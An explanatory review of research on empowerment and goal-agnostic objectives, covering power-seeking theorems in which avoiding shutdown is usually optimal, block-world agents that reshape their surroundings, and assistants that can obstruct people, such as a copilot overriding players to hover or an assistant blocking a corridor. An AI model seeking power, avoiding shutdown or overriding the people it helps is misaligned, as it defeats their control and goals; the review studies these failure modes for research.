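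Jung and colleagues add noise to their simulations, and enough of it would solve the pointer problem. If each final position varied at random by about a centimetre, choosing among positions within one millimetre would carry less than 0.002 bits. But the right amount of noise depends on the task, since a millimetre matters when threading a needle but not when crossing a room. A designer therefore needs some idea of the tasks to choose the noise level, which a goal-agnostic objective was supposed to make unnecessary.

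The pointer has a finite number of positions, so the guarantee for unknown rewards applies to it. The two results are consistent because the guarantee assumes that each position's reward is independent of the others. Two positions a thousandth of a millimetre apart could have completely different rewards, as if one were on a switch and the other beside it. Rewards in most physical tasks are not independent in this way. When the rewards of neighbouring positions rise and fall together, having many positions to choose from helps much less.

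### When some goals are likelier than others

The guarantee also weakens in a world of separate cells if rewards are more likely to follow some patterns than others. The theorem assumes that rewards vary equally along all patterns, such as "higher on the left than on the right" or "the same everywhere". Ji and colleagues show that when rewards vary unequally, the guaranteed gain shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation along the pattern where they vary least, and falls to zero if they never vary along some pattern.

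The actual gain can also be zero. For any number of skills, Ji and colleagues construct an environment where the skills lead to different states but choosing among them adds no reward on average. This can happen if all the states the agent can reach always have equal rewards. An agent that can enter any of 1,024 rooms has up to 10 bits of empowerment, but if the rooms always have equal rewards, it does no better than an agent that can enter only one of them. Making the rewards larger would not help, because the differences between rooms would still be zero.

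A state with few options can also be the better place to wait when some goals are more likely than others. Suppose the goal has a 60% chance of being in one cell that the agent can reach only from B, and the other 40% is spread evenly over the remaining 15 cells. The agent then succeeds 63% of the time from B and 21% of the time from A. B becomes the better choice once the chance of that one cell exceeds 7/22, or about 32%. A's empowerment stays at 3 bits and B's at 1 bit, because empowerment does not depend on where the goal is likely to be.

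Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which an assistant makes this mistake on someone else's behalf. A person has one of four goals, and the assistant chooses between two interfaces for them. One has seven switches that serve none of the goals, and it blocks the way to all four. At each of three steps, the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories rather than final states, which gives an empowerment of 9 bits. The other interface disables the switches and lets the person reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would give them the switches, and they would never reach their goal. Adding switches or steps can make the gap between the two scores arbitrarily large.

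The opposite case, where a person can attain all their goals but has almost no empowerment, is impossible. If someone can reliably attain any of four mutually exclusive goals, an onlooker could tell from the result which goal they were pursuing, so their actions must be able to carry at least 2 bits of information. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a more general inequality that also covers people who attain their goals only some of the time. Low empowerment is therefore a fairly reliable sign that a person cannot attain many different goals, but high empowerment does not show that they can attain any goal they care about.

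### Keeping options open for the sake of a reward

A well-known set of theorems appears to give the hypothesis stronger support. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best policy usually looks like when an agent does have a reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)],

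where V(*s*) is the discounted reward that the best policy earns from state *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward that the agent cannot affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that an agent at A or B moves to a cell in one step and stays there. A then has a POWER of 8/9, the average value of the highest of eight rewards, and B has 2/3. A state in which the agent is permanently shut down has 1/2, because the agent can't choose another state. Unlike empowerment, POWER takes rewards into account, so its values depend on which reward functions are averaged.

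Turner and colleagues prove a result that holds for any reward function. They reassign the function's values to the states in every possible way, and show that an action that leads to more options than another is optimal in at least as many of these rearrangements. Suppose an agent must commit itself to A, which leads to eight cells, or B, which leads to two. If the agent cares only about the long run and gives every cell a different reward, the best cell is one that A leads to in 80% of the rearrangements, so going to A is optimal in those. By the same reasoning, avoiding shutdown is optimal in most rearrangements, because a shut-down agent is stuck in a single state.

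The theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. The futures that follow the first action must include a copy of those that follow the second, so that swapping pairs of states would turn the second set into part of the first. The agent must also have no other way to reach the states involved. A and B meet both conditions, since one can swap B with A and B's two cells with two of A's. Turner and colleagues say these symmetry conditions are hard to satisfy in general. They also prove a version for agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, which compares only where the agents can end up and applies to more environments, though irregular randomness in the dynamics can still break the symmetry. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli point out that the original results also assume a fully observable environment and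 an optimal policy, and they consider decision-makers that range from optimal to random.

None of this shows that an agent serves a particular reward by maximizing its options. "Most" refers to a count of rearrangements, but a designer has one reward in mind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of an agent that can shut itself down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It values shutdown at 3, two of the states on the left at 2 each and two on the right at 1 each. It does best by shutting down, even though another choice would be best under most rearrangements of these values. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, so some rearrangements are likelier than others.

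Thorstad also shows that the result depends on what counts as a separate state. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. He doubts that a sophisticated agent would be drawn to Dreamland by its size, since the agent would see that the states there are much alike and value them similarly. This is another form of the pointer problem, because counting states treats options that hardly differ as separate options.

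Turner and colleagues add that seeking power can be suboptimal even for most reward functions. POWER is an average, so a few very high rewards can raise it, while "most" counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally. They describe an environment where the two disagree and the route through the state with more POWER is usually not the best one.

A simpler difference between their agents and one that maximizes empowerment is that an agent with a reward keeps its options open so that it can use one of them. At the fork, it goes to A because its best cell is probably there, and then it enters that cell. Suppose instead that the agent maximizes only empowerment, can wait at A indefinitely, and can never leave a cell it has entered. Entering any cell would reduce its empowerment from about 3 bits to zero, so it would stay at A and never reach the goal, even though it could have reached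 it from there half the time.

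## What agents that seek their own empowerment do in different environments

An agent that seeks only empowerment may wait at a good junction forever if its world contains only places to go. If the world also contains things it can move, the agent can raise its empowerment by rebuilding its surroundings. Salge and colleagues demonstrated this in 2014 in a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. The objective was the same in every run, but some agents built staircases or bridges, others hollowed out the ground, and one type hardly touched anything.

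### One objective, three bodies

Each cell of the block world holds earth, the agent or nothing. On every turn the agent chooses one of 12 actions. It can move in four directions, act on any of the six adjacent cells, do nothing, or destroy the block it is carrying. Acting on a cell picks up the block there if the agent is empty-handed, and otherwise puts a block down. The agent falls if there is nothing beneath it, but earth blocks stay in place even in mid-air.

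For each possible action, the agent estimates the empowerment of the resulting state by sampling 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counting the different places they reach. It then takes the action with the highest count. There are about 15 quadrillion possible sequences (12^15), so the count is rough and varies from one attempt to the next. The count covers only the agent's own location, so moving a block can raise it only if that changes where the agent can go. In Klyubin and colleagues' grid, the box's position was also part of the state, so pushing the box raised the score directly.

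In their first experiment, Salge and colleagues used a world three cells long, three wide and eight high, with solid earth in the lowest five levels. They placed an agent on the surface and let it act for 1,000 turns. The standard agent, which can climb one block at a time, usually dug down first and then used the blocks to build something like a staircase to the upper levels. In a typical run, its empowerment rose until about turn 700 and then stayed at its peak.

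An agent that could fly also dug down, but it destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. It cleared the middle of the world and often left the corners standing, because removing them gained too little to make up for leaving its central position.

An agent that could neither fly nor climb usually stayed where it was, since it could never have got out of a hole. Its empowerment score still included the underground cells, because it could have dug down to them once. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed variant, "sustainable empowerment", that counts only states from which the agent could return. Ordinary empowerment discourages an irreversible step only if it would leave the agent with fewer options.

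Salge and colleagues also estimated how much empowerment an agent with a different body would have had in the same position. The climber's finished world gave the other two types less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flyer's world suited the others badly. Between turns 500 and 600, the climber happened to create a world that was good for a flyer, but it then kept building. A second climber could have used the staircase immediately. A newcomer might therefore gain or lose from the rebuilding, depending largely on how closely its body resembled the builder's. The builder's objective did not include these effects on others.

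### Lava

The other two experiments used the climbing agent and added lava, which kills the agent if it is in an adjacent cell. A dead agent's commands have no effect, so its empowerment is zero. This gives the agent a reason to stay alive, although its objective has no term for death.

In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world and the agent started on the smaller side. It usually picked up a block one cell away from the stream, set it down over the middle of the stream and crossed. It built this bridge without planning to, since it compared only the states one action away. Each action raised its count, presumably because more of the simulated sequences then ended on the far side. After crossing, the agent's behaviour varied much more from run to run, because nothing else it could build would raise the count as much.

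The third experiment began with lava above ground in one corner and the agent in another, and the lava spread every five turns. In about 50 runs, no agent died. Every run had the same starting layout, but random sampling led to three different outcomes. Most often, the agent put a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. Sometimes this was an island of a single block, where the agent did nothing. Next most often, it dug a hole, covered the top and made tunnels, which left it with more options than an island did. In other runs, it blocked the lava with a dam and a trench, mostly because it had already happened to move some blocks into useful places.

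Salge and colleagues point out that a designer could also make an agent avoid lava by penalizing contact with it, but that such an agent would have no reason to dig tunnels afterwards. This is a fair argument for the versatility of empowerment, but someone who cared about the surface of this world would have been happy only with the dam. The objective ranked outcomes by the number of places the agent could reach, so an agent with a good tunnel had no reason to save the land above it.

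### From blocks to Crafter

These agents had an exact simulator of a small, deterministic world. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues used learned estimates in much larger environments. In each episode, a policy that seeks out empowered states acts for the first 100 steps. A randomly chosen skill then takes over for up to 900 steps in Crafter and 300 in the robot simulations. They describe this as gathering empowerment and then spending it. The fixed switch also keeps the agent from waiting forever, because it has to use its options after 100 steps even if that lowers its empowerment.

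Craftax-Classic, a version of Crafter, has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie. The agents unlocked seven or eight of these per episode, while the best earlier method for exploring without the game's rewards unlocked about 5.5. In one episode, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within the first 100 steps. From there, it made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy, depending on which skill it used.

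Some of this lead over earlier methods may come from extra experience. Ji and colleagues say that both methods trained for a billion steps, but their list of settings shows two billion for their own runs. That figure also excludes 0.9 simulated steps for each step counted.

Achievements and empowerment can also diverge. The skills' reward includes a correction term that makes the estimate a valid lower bound on empowerment but discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues phase it in during training. When they left the term out, the agents unlocked more than nine achievements, but the quantity the agents maximized no longer estimated empowerment. When they applied the term from the start, the agents unlocked far fewer. Much of the agents' success therefore seems to come from exploring early in training, and not only from maximizing empowerment.

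The agents gathered wood and saplings, which makes sense for an objective that measures control over the inventory, because materials determine what an agent can make. At night they built houses out of plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues show examples of such building from all five training runs but don't report how often it happened.

The agents also dodged and killed zombies and skeletons. For comparison, Ji and colleagues trained an agent with a reward of one point for every step it survived. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. They give no figures for this comparison, so it isn't clear which agent lived longer, or whether spending time on crafting made the empowered agent less safe.

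### What counts as the future state

The designer's choice of which variables make up the future state can change an agent's behaviour as much as a new body does. In one simulation, *Scaling Empowered Agents* places a four-legged robot, the ant, in a walled arena with a ball. Ji and colleagues first defined the future state as all 42 numbers that describe the scene, including the ant's joint angles and the positions of the ant and the ball. The ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, and its skills then moved it in different directions. In another version, AntSoccer, they included only the ball's two coordinates. The ant walked to the ball, and its skills kicked and dribbled the ball in different directions.

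The two versions had different layouts, which weakens the comparison. In AntSoccer the ball started at the centre of the arena, so an ant heading for the centre would have reached it anyway. In the other version the ball lay 1.5 metres beyond the centre. The ant's behaviour after reaching the ball is better evidence than where it went. In AntSoccer, its skills moved the ball to 539 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares during training.

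Two older neural-network methods did worse in both versions. With all 42 numbers counted, the ant barely moved under either method, and in AntSoccer one of them sometimes made it kick the ball into a corner, where the ball is harder to control. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for these methods because no complete public version existed, so the methods might do better if their inventors implemented them.

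In another simulation, BuilderBench, a robot gripper works in a play area with three cubes that start in a corner. Ji and colleagues included only the cubes' nine coordinates in the state used by the objective. The gripper moved behind the cubes and stayed there, and its skills then knocked them in different directions. Including an object in the state rewards the agent for being able to change it, even if the designer might have hoped the agent would take care of it. Anyone who wanted these cubes left in their corner would have been better off if the objective had ignored them.

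The same reasoning explains why Ji and colleagues left health, hunger and thirst out of the count in Crafter. Suppose a living agent's health runs from 1 to 9. An agent that had a different skill for reaching each level, including the lowest, would have log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, of control over its health, while one that was always at 9 would have none. They counted only the 12 numbers that describe the inventory. The agent could still observe its health, and it had a reason to stay alive, because a dead agent cannot change its inventory.

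The objective does not protect a variable, whether or not the designer counts it toward the agent's empowerment. The agent benefits from being able to change the variables that are counted, and it treats the rest as means or obstacles, as the flying agent treated the earth.

Salge and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which each empowerment-seeking agent had a sensor that counted the other agents nearby. The agents formed clusters, because their sensors could give different readings only when other agents were close by.

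### Control that is worth nothing

In a continuous world, an agent can in theory earn an unlimited score from differences too small to matter, and Ji and colleagues observed this problem in practice. If the classifier that rewards the agent's skills is sensitive enough, it can distinguish them by tiny movements. With the version that overfitted to the starting state, the ant's estimated empowerment rose while the ant hardly moved. A more flexible classifier produced higher estimates than the standard method in the 42-number version, but the ant ended up far from the centre. In AntSoccer, with the same flexible classifier, the ball reached only 280 squares, compared with 539, and most skills barely moved it. Estimates from different classifiers are not directly comparable, but a high estimate does not guarantee useful control.

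Ji and colleagues use two precautions. Like Jung and colleagues, they add random noise, in their case to the states that the classifier sees in training. They also restrict how it scores a skill. It turns the starting state *s* and a later state *s′* into lists of numbers, φ(*s*) and φ(*s′*), and scores a skill with label *z* by

*z* · (φ(*s′*) − φ(*s*)),

which is high if the state has changed in the direction that *z* points. Skills then have to push the state in different directions to earn a good score. As a check, Ji and colleagues measured how far the robots were from the centre, the ball or the cubes. This is sensible, but it requires the designer to know roughly what good behaviour would look like.

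Neither precaution helps if an object really responds to the agent in many ways. Belikov describes an agent that becomes fixated on a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to operate and gives immediate, predictable results. He compares this to people getting hooked on computer games.

Suppose a dial with 32 settings stands on a large open floor, and an agent beside it can choose any setting in one action. Elsewhere, the agent can move in four directions or stay put, so its empowerment over one step is 2.32 bits. Beside the dial there are 36 possible results, so its empowerment is 5.17 bits.

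A longer horizon makes the attraction to the dial stronger. In ten steps, an agent far from the dial can reach 221 cells, for an empowerment of 7.79 bits. An agent beside the dial can turn it and then walk away, which gives 5,832 combinations of setting and position, or 12.51 bits. The advantage of being near the dial grows from 2.85 bits to 4.72.

The side effect depends on which kind of empowerment the agent maximizes. Suppose an agent can turn a dial that controls the heating in someone's house. Potential empowerment rewards the agent for being able to turn the dial, so it can stand next to the dial without turning it, where it would be in the way. With effective empowerment, the agent has to vary its actions to earn the reward, so it would keep turning the dial at random and changing the temperature.

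Belikov gives further examples of control without a purpose. An agent with a notebook might fill it with random symbols, because a later reader could tell from the page exactly what the agent had done. Two agents that always answer each other predictably could earn the maximum reward by exchanging messages, whatever the messages meant. With 32 possible messages, the reward would be 5 bits per exchange.

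### Noise holds a curious agent

Curiosity, another goal-agnostic objective, has almost the opposite weakness. In its simplest form, it rewards an agent for reaching states that its model of the world predicts badly. This should lead the agent to seek out what it has not yet learned, but pure noise stays unpredictable however long the agent watches it, so it keeps generating reward. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by adding to a maze a television that switched to a random channel when the agent took an action. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually learned to reach the maze's reward consistently.

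Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, built a simpler test on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while every visit to a cell in the other half produces a new random pattern. An agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within a few thousand steps. After 35,000 steps, its average error on the learnable patterns was 7.11, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang's solution was to estimate how much of the error learning could not remove and subtract that from the reward. Their agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half and reduced its average error on those patterns to 1.86.

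An agent that sought empowerment over the pixels would stay away from the random half, where its moves have no influence on the next pattern. In the learnable half, the next pattern reveals which way it moved. If it sought empowerment over its position instead, it would have no reason to favour either half, because its moves are equally reliable in both. The television in the maze would not keep the agent watching either, because a choice between changing to a random channel and leaving the set alone gives at most 1 bit of empowerment. A remote control that selected any of 100 channels would give up to 6.6 bits, and could keep the agent there much as the dial does.

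An agent that avoids noise may explore too little if it has to learn how the world works. Salge and colleagues note that an agent with little experience of a place may predict its outcomes poorly and treat the place as noisy. It would then avoid the place, even though it might have gained a great deal of control there.

### Limited energy

Belikov thinks changing the agent probably cannot cure fixation, because every reward based on information has some version of the problem. He proposes changes to the environment instead. In his main proposal, each action uses energy, and when energy runs low, the agent's movements become weaker and less predictable. This noise lowers its empowerment, so it has a reason to find food or a charging point even though eating earns no reward in itself.

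This would limit how long an agent could spend at the dial in one stretch, but it would not make the dial less attractive. Belikov expects the agent to cycle between foraging, playing and returning to base. If the dial stood next to a charging point, the agent would hardly need to leave it. Belikov proposes to test the idea in a world of predators and prey by measuring how much time the predators spend on a controllable toy, but he reports no results.

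*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compared several objectives for agents that have limited energy and must find food. The agent that sought empowerment, which planned five steps ahead, explored only its local area because it did not systematically evaluate more distant alternatives. An agent that followed the Maximum Occupancy Principle, which rewards varied actions and outcomes, explored widely while it had plenty of energy and switched to goal-directed behaviour when its energy fell to about 15 units. So limited energy can make an agent alternate between exploring and looking for food, but how widely it explores also depends on its objective and how far ahead it plans.

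Other agents might also break a fixation by disturbing the dial, competing for it or changing the world around it. Belikov thinks this could fail if the others behave so predictably that they cause no disturbance, or if the agents divide the territory so that each has a toy to itself.

### Several agents at once

Shah and colleagues worked out what happens when every agent in a group pursues its own empowerment. In their method, each agent treats the effects of the others' actions as noise. They approximate the dynamics by assuming that actions are small and that their effects add up. If an agent is trying to control a single number, such as an angle, its empowerment is then

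½ log₂ (1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference)).

The signal is the variance in that number that the agent's own actions can produce, and the interference is the variance that other agents' actions produce. With a signal of 15 and sensor noise of 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If a neighbour adds interference of 4, the agent has only 1 bit, although its own actions can still change the number as much as before.

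Each agent has a limited amount of power to distribute over its possible actions. The method optimizes one agent's distribution at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through the agents until none could do better by changing its own distribution alone (a Nash equilibrium). Each agent then assumes the others will do nothing at that moment and takes the action that most increases its own empowerment.

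Shah and colleagues first tested empowerment-seeking agents on two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum, and its empowerment counted only its influence over that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position together, though each generally had less empowerment there than a dominant agent had. The objective did not refer to dominance or cooperation. The outcome depended on the agents' relative strength and on the tendon, which was their only means of affecting each other.

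Their second test was a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. Under these rules alone, all the agents ended up heading the same way, and their average empowerment fell as each lost control over its direction. Shah and colleagues then let each agent adjust its turning to increase its empowerment over its own heading. The flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

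What the agents count may also affect their behavior. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with an earlier model in which each agent tried to maximize the number of different views it could reach, and the agents stayed together and flew in the same direction. The two models also have different dynamics and actions, so what the agents counted may not fully explain the difference in behavior.

In both tests, Shah and colleagues also had some agents work to increase another agent's empowerment instead of their own. When the right-hand pendulum did this for the left-hand one, the left-hand pendulum could reach the upright position at strengths where it would otherwise have failed. In a flock of 100, 99 agents worked to increase the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the direction of the others, who aligned with one another and gave up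 their freedom to choose a heading.

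## Helping one person without knowing their goals

The 99 agents that raised their leader's empowerment had no information about where the leader should fly. Assistance by empowerment applies the same idea to people. An assistant that can't tell what someone wants can still try to make more outcomes possible for them.

The usual alternative, goal inference, depends on a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a paper on assistive robot arms, splits the problem into finding the likely goals in the current scene, inferring which one the person has, and turning that goal into helpful movements. It stresses that the choice of candidate goals is critical.

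Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to be heading for door A or door B. In its model, people step towards their intended door 90% of the time and towards the other 10%. After one step towards B, the robot gives B a probability of 90%, and after three steps 99.9%. If the person is going to a cupboard next to B, and the cupboard isn't on the robot's list of possible goals, the robot becomes almost certain of the wrong goal, and every further step makes it more certain.

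The model of the person can also be wrong. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) warns that help based on a bad model may come at the wrong time, be too strong or conflict with the shared aim. Widening someone's options makes such guesses unnecessary and also leaves more of the work to them. Du and colleagues give the example of a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or clear the hallway and let them walk wherever they like.

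### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

In 2020, Du and colleagues compared the two approaches on a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can move a block into any free neighbouring cell. It calculates empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible futures and counting the different final arrangements of person and blocks. The person heads straight for the goal, and a trial fails if they don't reach it within 1,000 steps. The table gives the results of 100 trials with random goals. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

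| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every cell as a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
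| Maximizes the variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was faster with a short, correct list of possible goals, and much less reliable otherwise. It failed when the assistant put a block on top of the real goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. A real person would probably have pointed or complained, so the simulation exaggerates this problem. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that moment would have solved the problem, because moving the block away would give the person more room.

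Their second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot program received the player's commands and replaced any that it estimated to be much worse than the best available command. It observed the spacecraft's movements and the player's last 20 commands, but not the flags. The copilot's reward was the game's own reward for landing plus a small bonus for the variance of the spacecraft's final position in ten random simulated flights.

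The bonus helped most of the simulated players. One that chose the wrong command 30% of the time landed in 31% of games with the bonus and 8.5% without it. Another, which tended to repeat its previous command, did about equally well with and without the bonus. Du and colleagues then recruited 20 people, who played 50 games with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. They landed in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it.

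The players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control over the spacecraft higher, at 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest this was because the copilot kept the spacecraft steady but left them less control over the side thrusters.

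A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS questioned whether this was really help without a goal. The copilot earned a reward for landing and saw the player's recent commands, so it could work out where the player was trying to land. The researchers agreed that the copilot would implicitly infer the goal from the commands, although it had no explicit list of candidate goals. They added that the landing reward was necessary because empowerment alone could fail. The user study therefore shows that a bonus for control can improve an assistant that already has a task reward and clues about the goal, but not that the bonus could replace them.

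### Assistants that learn from observation

Franzmeyer and colleagues replaced empowerment with measures of choice, such as the number of states the user can reach, so that an assistant could learn by watching. They tested this with simulated users. In one small grid, the user's apple lay behind a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. If the assistant looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later rewards, it went to the switch and stayed there.

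In a test that involved no movement, an assistant handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which used only two of the kinds. When the assistant handed them out at random, 34% of the consumers' attempts to use a resource failed. The failure rate was about 8% for an assistant trained on the consumers' actual preferences and 7% to 8% for assistants trained to maximize choice.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested assistants in two larger games. In the first, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and an assistant trained to increase the user's choice did about as well as one trained on the user's reward. In the second, three assistants protected a user from pursuers, and training on choice worked better than training on the user's reward. The researchers think this is because choice changes at every step, whereas the user's reward changes mainly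 when a pursuer catches the user.

In both games, the researchers rewarded the assistant for the user's immediate choice, which is the entropy of the user's next action. They calculated this entropy directly from the user's policy, so the games don't show that an assistant could have learned to help from observation alone. This objective also rewards the assistant when the user is undecided. That worked here because the simulated users were usually undecided when they had several good things to do.

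*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extended the approach to longer horizons and images. Its method, ESR, uses records of what the user and the assistant did and what happened later. One neural network scores possible future states using both agents' actions, and another scores them without the user's action. The assistant's reward is the first network's score for the state that actually followed, minus the second's. The reward is high when knowing what the user did makes the future easier to predict.

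On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, ESR eventually matched AvE but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. ESR was also tested in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained to imitate human players as the user. Across three kitchens, the pair scored 21% to 40% more with ESR than with a random assistant. An assistant that tried to infer the user's reward roughly matched the random one in two kitchens and did far worse in the third.

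In one kitchen, the ESR assistant waited for the user to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another onion to it, although a second pot was nearly full. The paper reasonably presents this as following the user's lead, but a hungry user might have preferred the assistant to finish filling the second pot.

The paper also proves that high effective empowerment guarantees the user a certain average reward if the assistant looks far enough ahead, the user's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and every state can be reached. These conditions exclude options that nobody wants and losses that nobody can undo, which are two of the main ways such help could go wrong. The experiments involved no real people.

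### A coding assistant that hands back control

The newest of these methods is Empower, which *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* introduced for language models that suggest code as a person types. Empower mainly decides where each suggestion should end.

The method finds the stopping points in existing programs. It cuts a program at some point and uses a language model to calculate the probability of each following token (a word or part of a word), given the code before it. It multiplies these probabilities one token at a time and keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability is above 2^(−η), where the designer chooses η. The assistant then learns to suggest that stretch.

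Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6. The combined probability is 0.92 after three tokens and 0.55 after four. With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer. With η = 4, the threshold is 0.0625, so the suggestion would include the fourth token. The language model that supplies the probabilities is given the code but not the problem it is supposed to solve. The model therefore tends to be uncertain about steps that depend on the problem, and the assistant leaves those steps to the programmer.

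Predictability is connected to empowerment because a predictable action carries little information. A programmer gives up little influence over the program by letting someone else type a line that was almost certain to come next. But unpredictable text isn't always important. A variable's name may be hard to guess even though any name would do, so Empower can stop at trivial choices as well as at real decisions.

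The paper reports that Empower raised a simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but individual results vary widely. One simulated programmer solved 28.2% of problems with a small Llama model trained with Empower and 9.7% with the same model trained to suggest the next 20 tokens, a gain of 191%. For two other assistant models, the gains were 31% and 72%.

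The baseline was also weak. The programmer solved 17.0% of the problems with the small Llama model before any fine-tuning, so training the model on stretches of fixed length had made it worse. Empower's gain over the original model was 66%, which is still large, but the tests did not include a programmer working alone, so they don't show how much either assistant helped overall.

Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. Fourteen said they would enjoy using Empower more. Empower made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person, compared with 333), and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The paper does not report whether people solved more problems with Empower.

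### Options that do not help

None of these methods measures whether a person's options are worth having. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue that their example of useless switches applies to AvE, choice and ESR whenever a person can control more things than they have goals.

They also describe a fault that would be more obvious to the user. Suppose a person has one of two goals, and an interface gives them the result they want 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing useful. Someone then rewires it so that the controls for each goal produce the other goal's result. If the person keeps using the same controls, they never get what they want. But an onlooker who sees the result still learns 0.9 bits about the person's goal, because the results are as easy to tell apart as before.

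Empowerment has the same limitation. If a copilot swapped the left and right thrusters, the player could still reach the same places, so the player's potential empowerment would not change. Lunar Lander players would probably adapt after a few crashes, but people who get only one attempt at a task might never have the chance to learn the new controls.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) raises the related objection that empowerment ignores the limits of human reasoning. A program with 1,000 different commands offers nearly 10 bits of potential empowerment, even if its user can find only 20 of those commands. Effective empowerment avoids this problem by counting only what people do, but then an assistant has little reason to restore an option that someone has stopped using. The person may have lost interest in it, or may have given up because it never worked.

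### When a person wants to commit

Once a player lands a spacecraft, they can no longer fly it somewhere else, so one NeurIPS reviewer suspected that the variance bonus would reward the copilot for preventing landings. Du and colleagues had seen this happen when they gave the bonus too much weight, with the copilot overriding the player and hovering.

Suppose landing earns 100 points and ends the game, while hovering earns a bonus of *b* points at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering forever is worth *b* / (1 − 0.99), or 100*b* points. If the game had no time limit, the copilot would do better by never landing whenever *b* is greater than 1. Du and colleagues avoided this by testing different weights for the bonus and choosing the one that produced the most landings. This works when the goal is known, but an assistant that doesn't know a person's goals has no comparable measure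 for tuning the weight.

In their reply to the reviewers, Du and colleagues give another example, in which a person's goal is inside a tunnel. Going in reduces the number of places the person can reach, so an assistant that maximized their empowerment would have a reason to keep them out. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes a more serious case. Having a child gives a couple fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent it for that reason.

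The problem is worst for the decisions people care about most, because marrying, buying a house or choosing a career all mean giving up alternatives. Some of these decisions also create options. A career gives people skills and money, which an assistant with a long enough horizon might count. But the assistant would still support the decision only for the options it creates, and would stop supporting it if the person chose a job they loved that gave them no further options.

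### How far ahead the assistant looks

Franzmeyer and colleagues found a similar failure in a grid where the user's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. The user could reach it without help. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the assistant blocked the user by standing in the entrance.

Suppose an open room leads to a dead-end corridor of four cells. In the middle of the room, the user has five possible next cells, counting the one they are in, but at the end of the corridor they have only two. An assistant that looks one step ahead can therefore keep the score high by keeping the user out of the corridor. With a 12-step horizon, the user has time to walk in and out again, so being in the corridor lowers the score only slightly, while blocking it removes four cells from the count. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' grid, an assistant with that horizon stayed out of the user's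 way.

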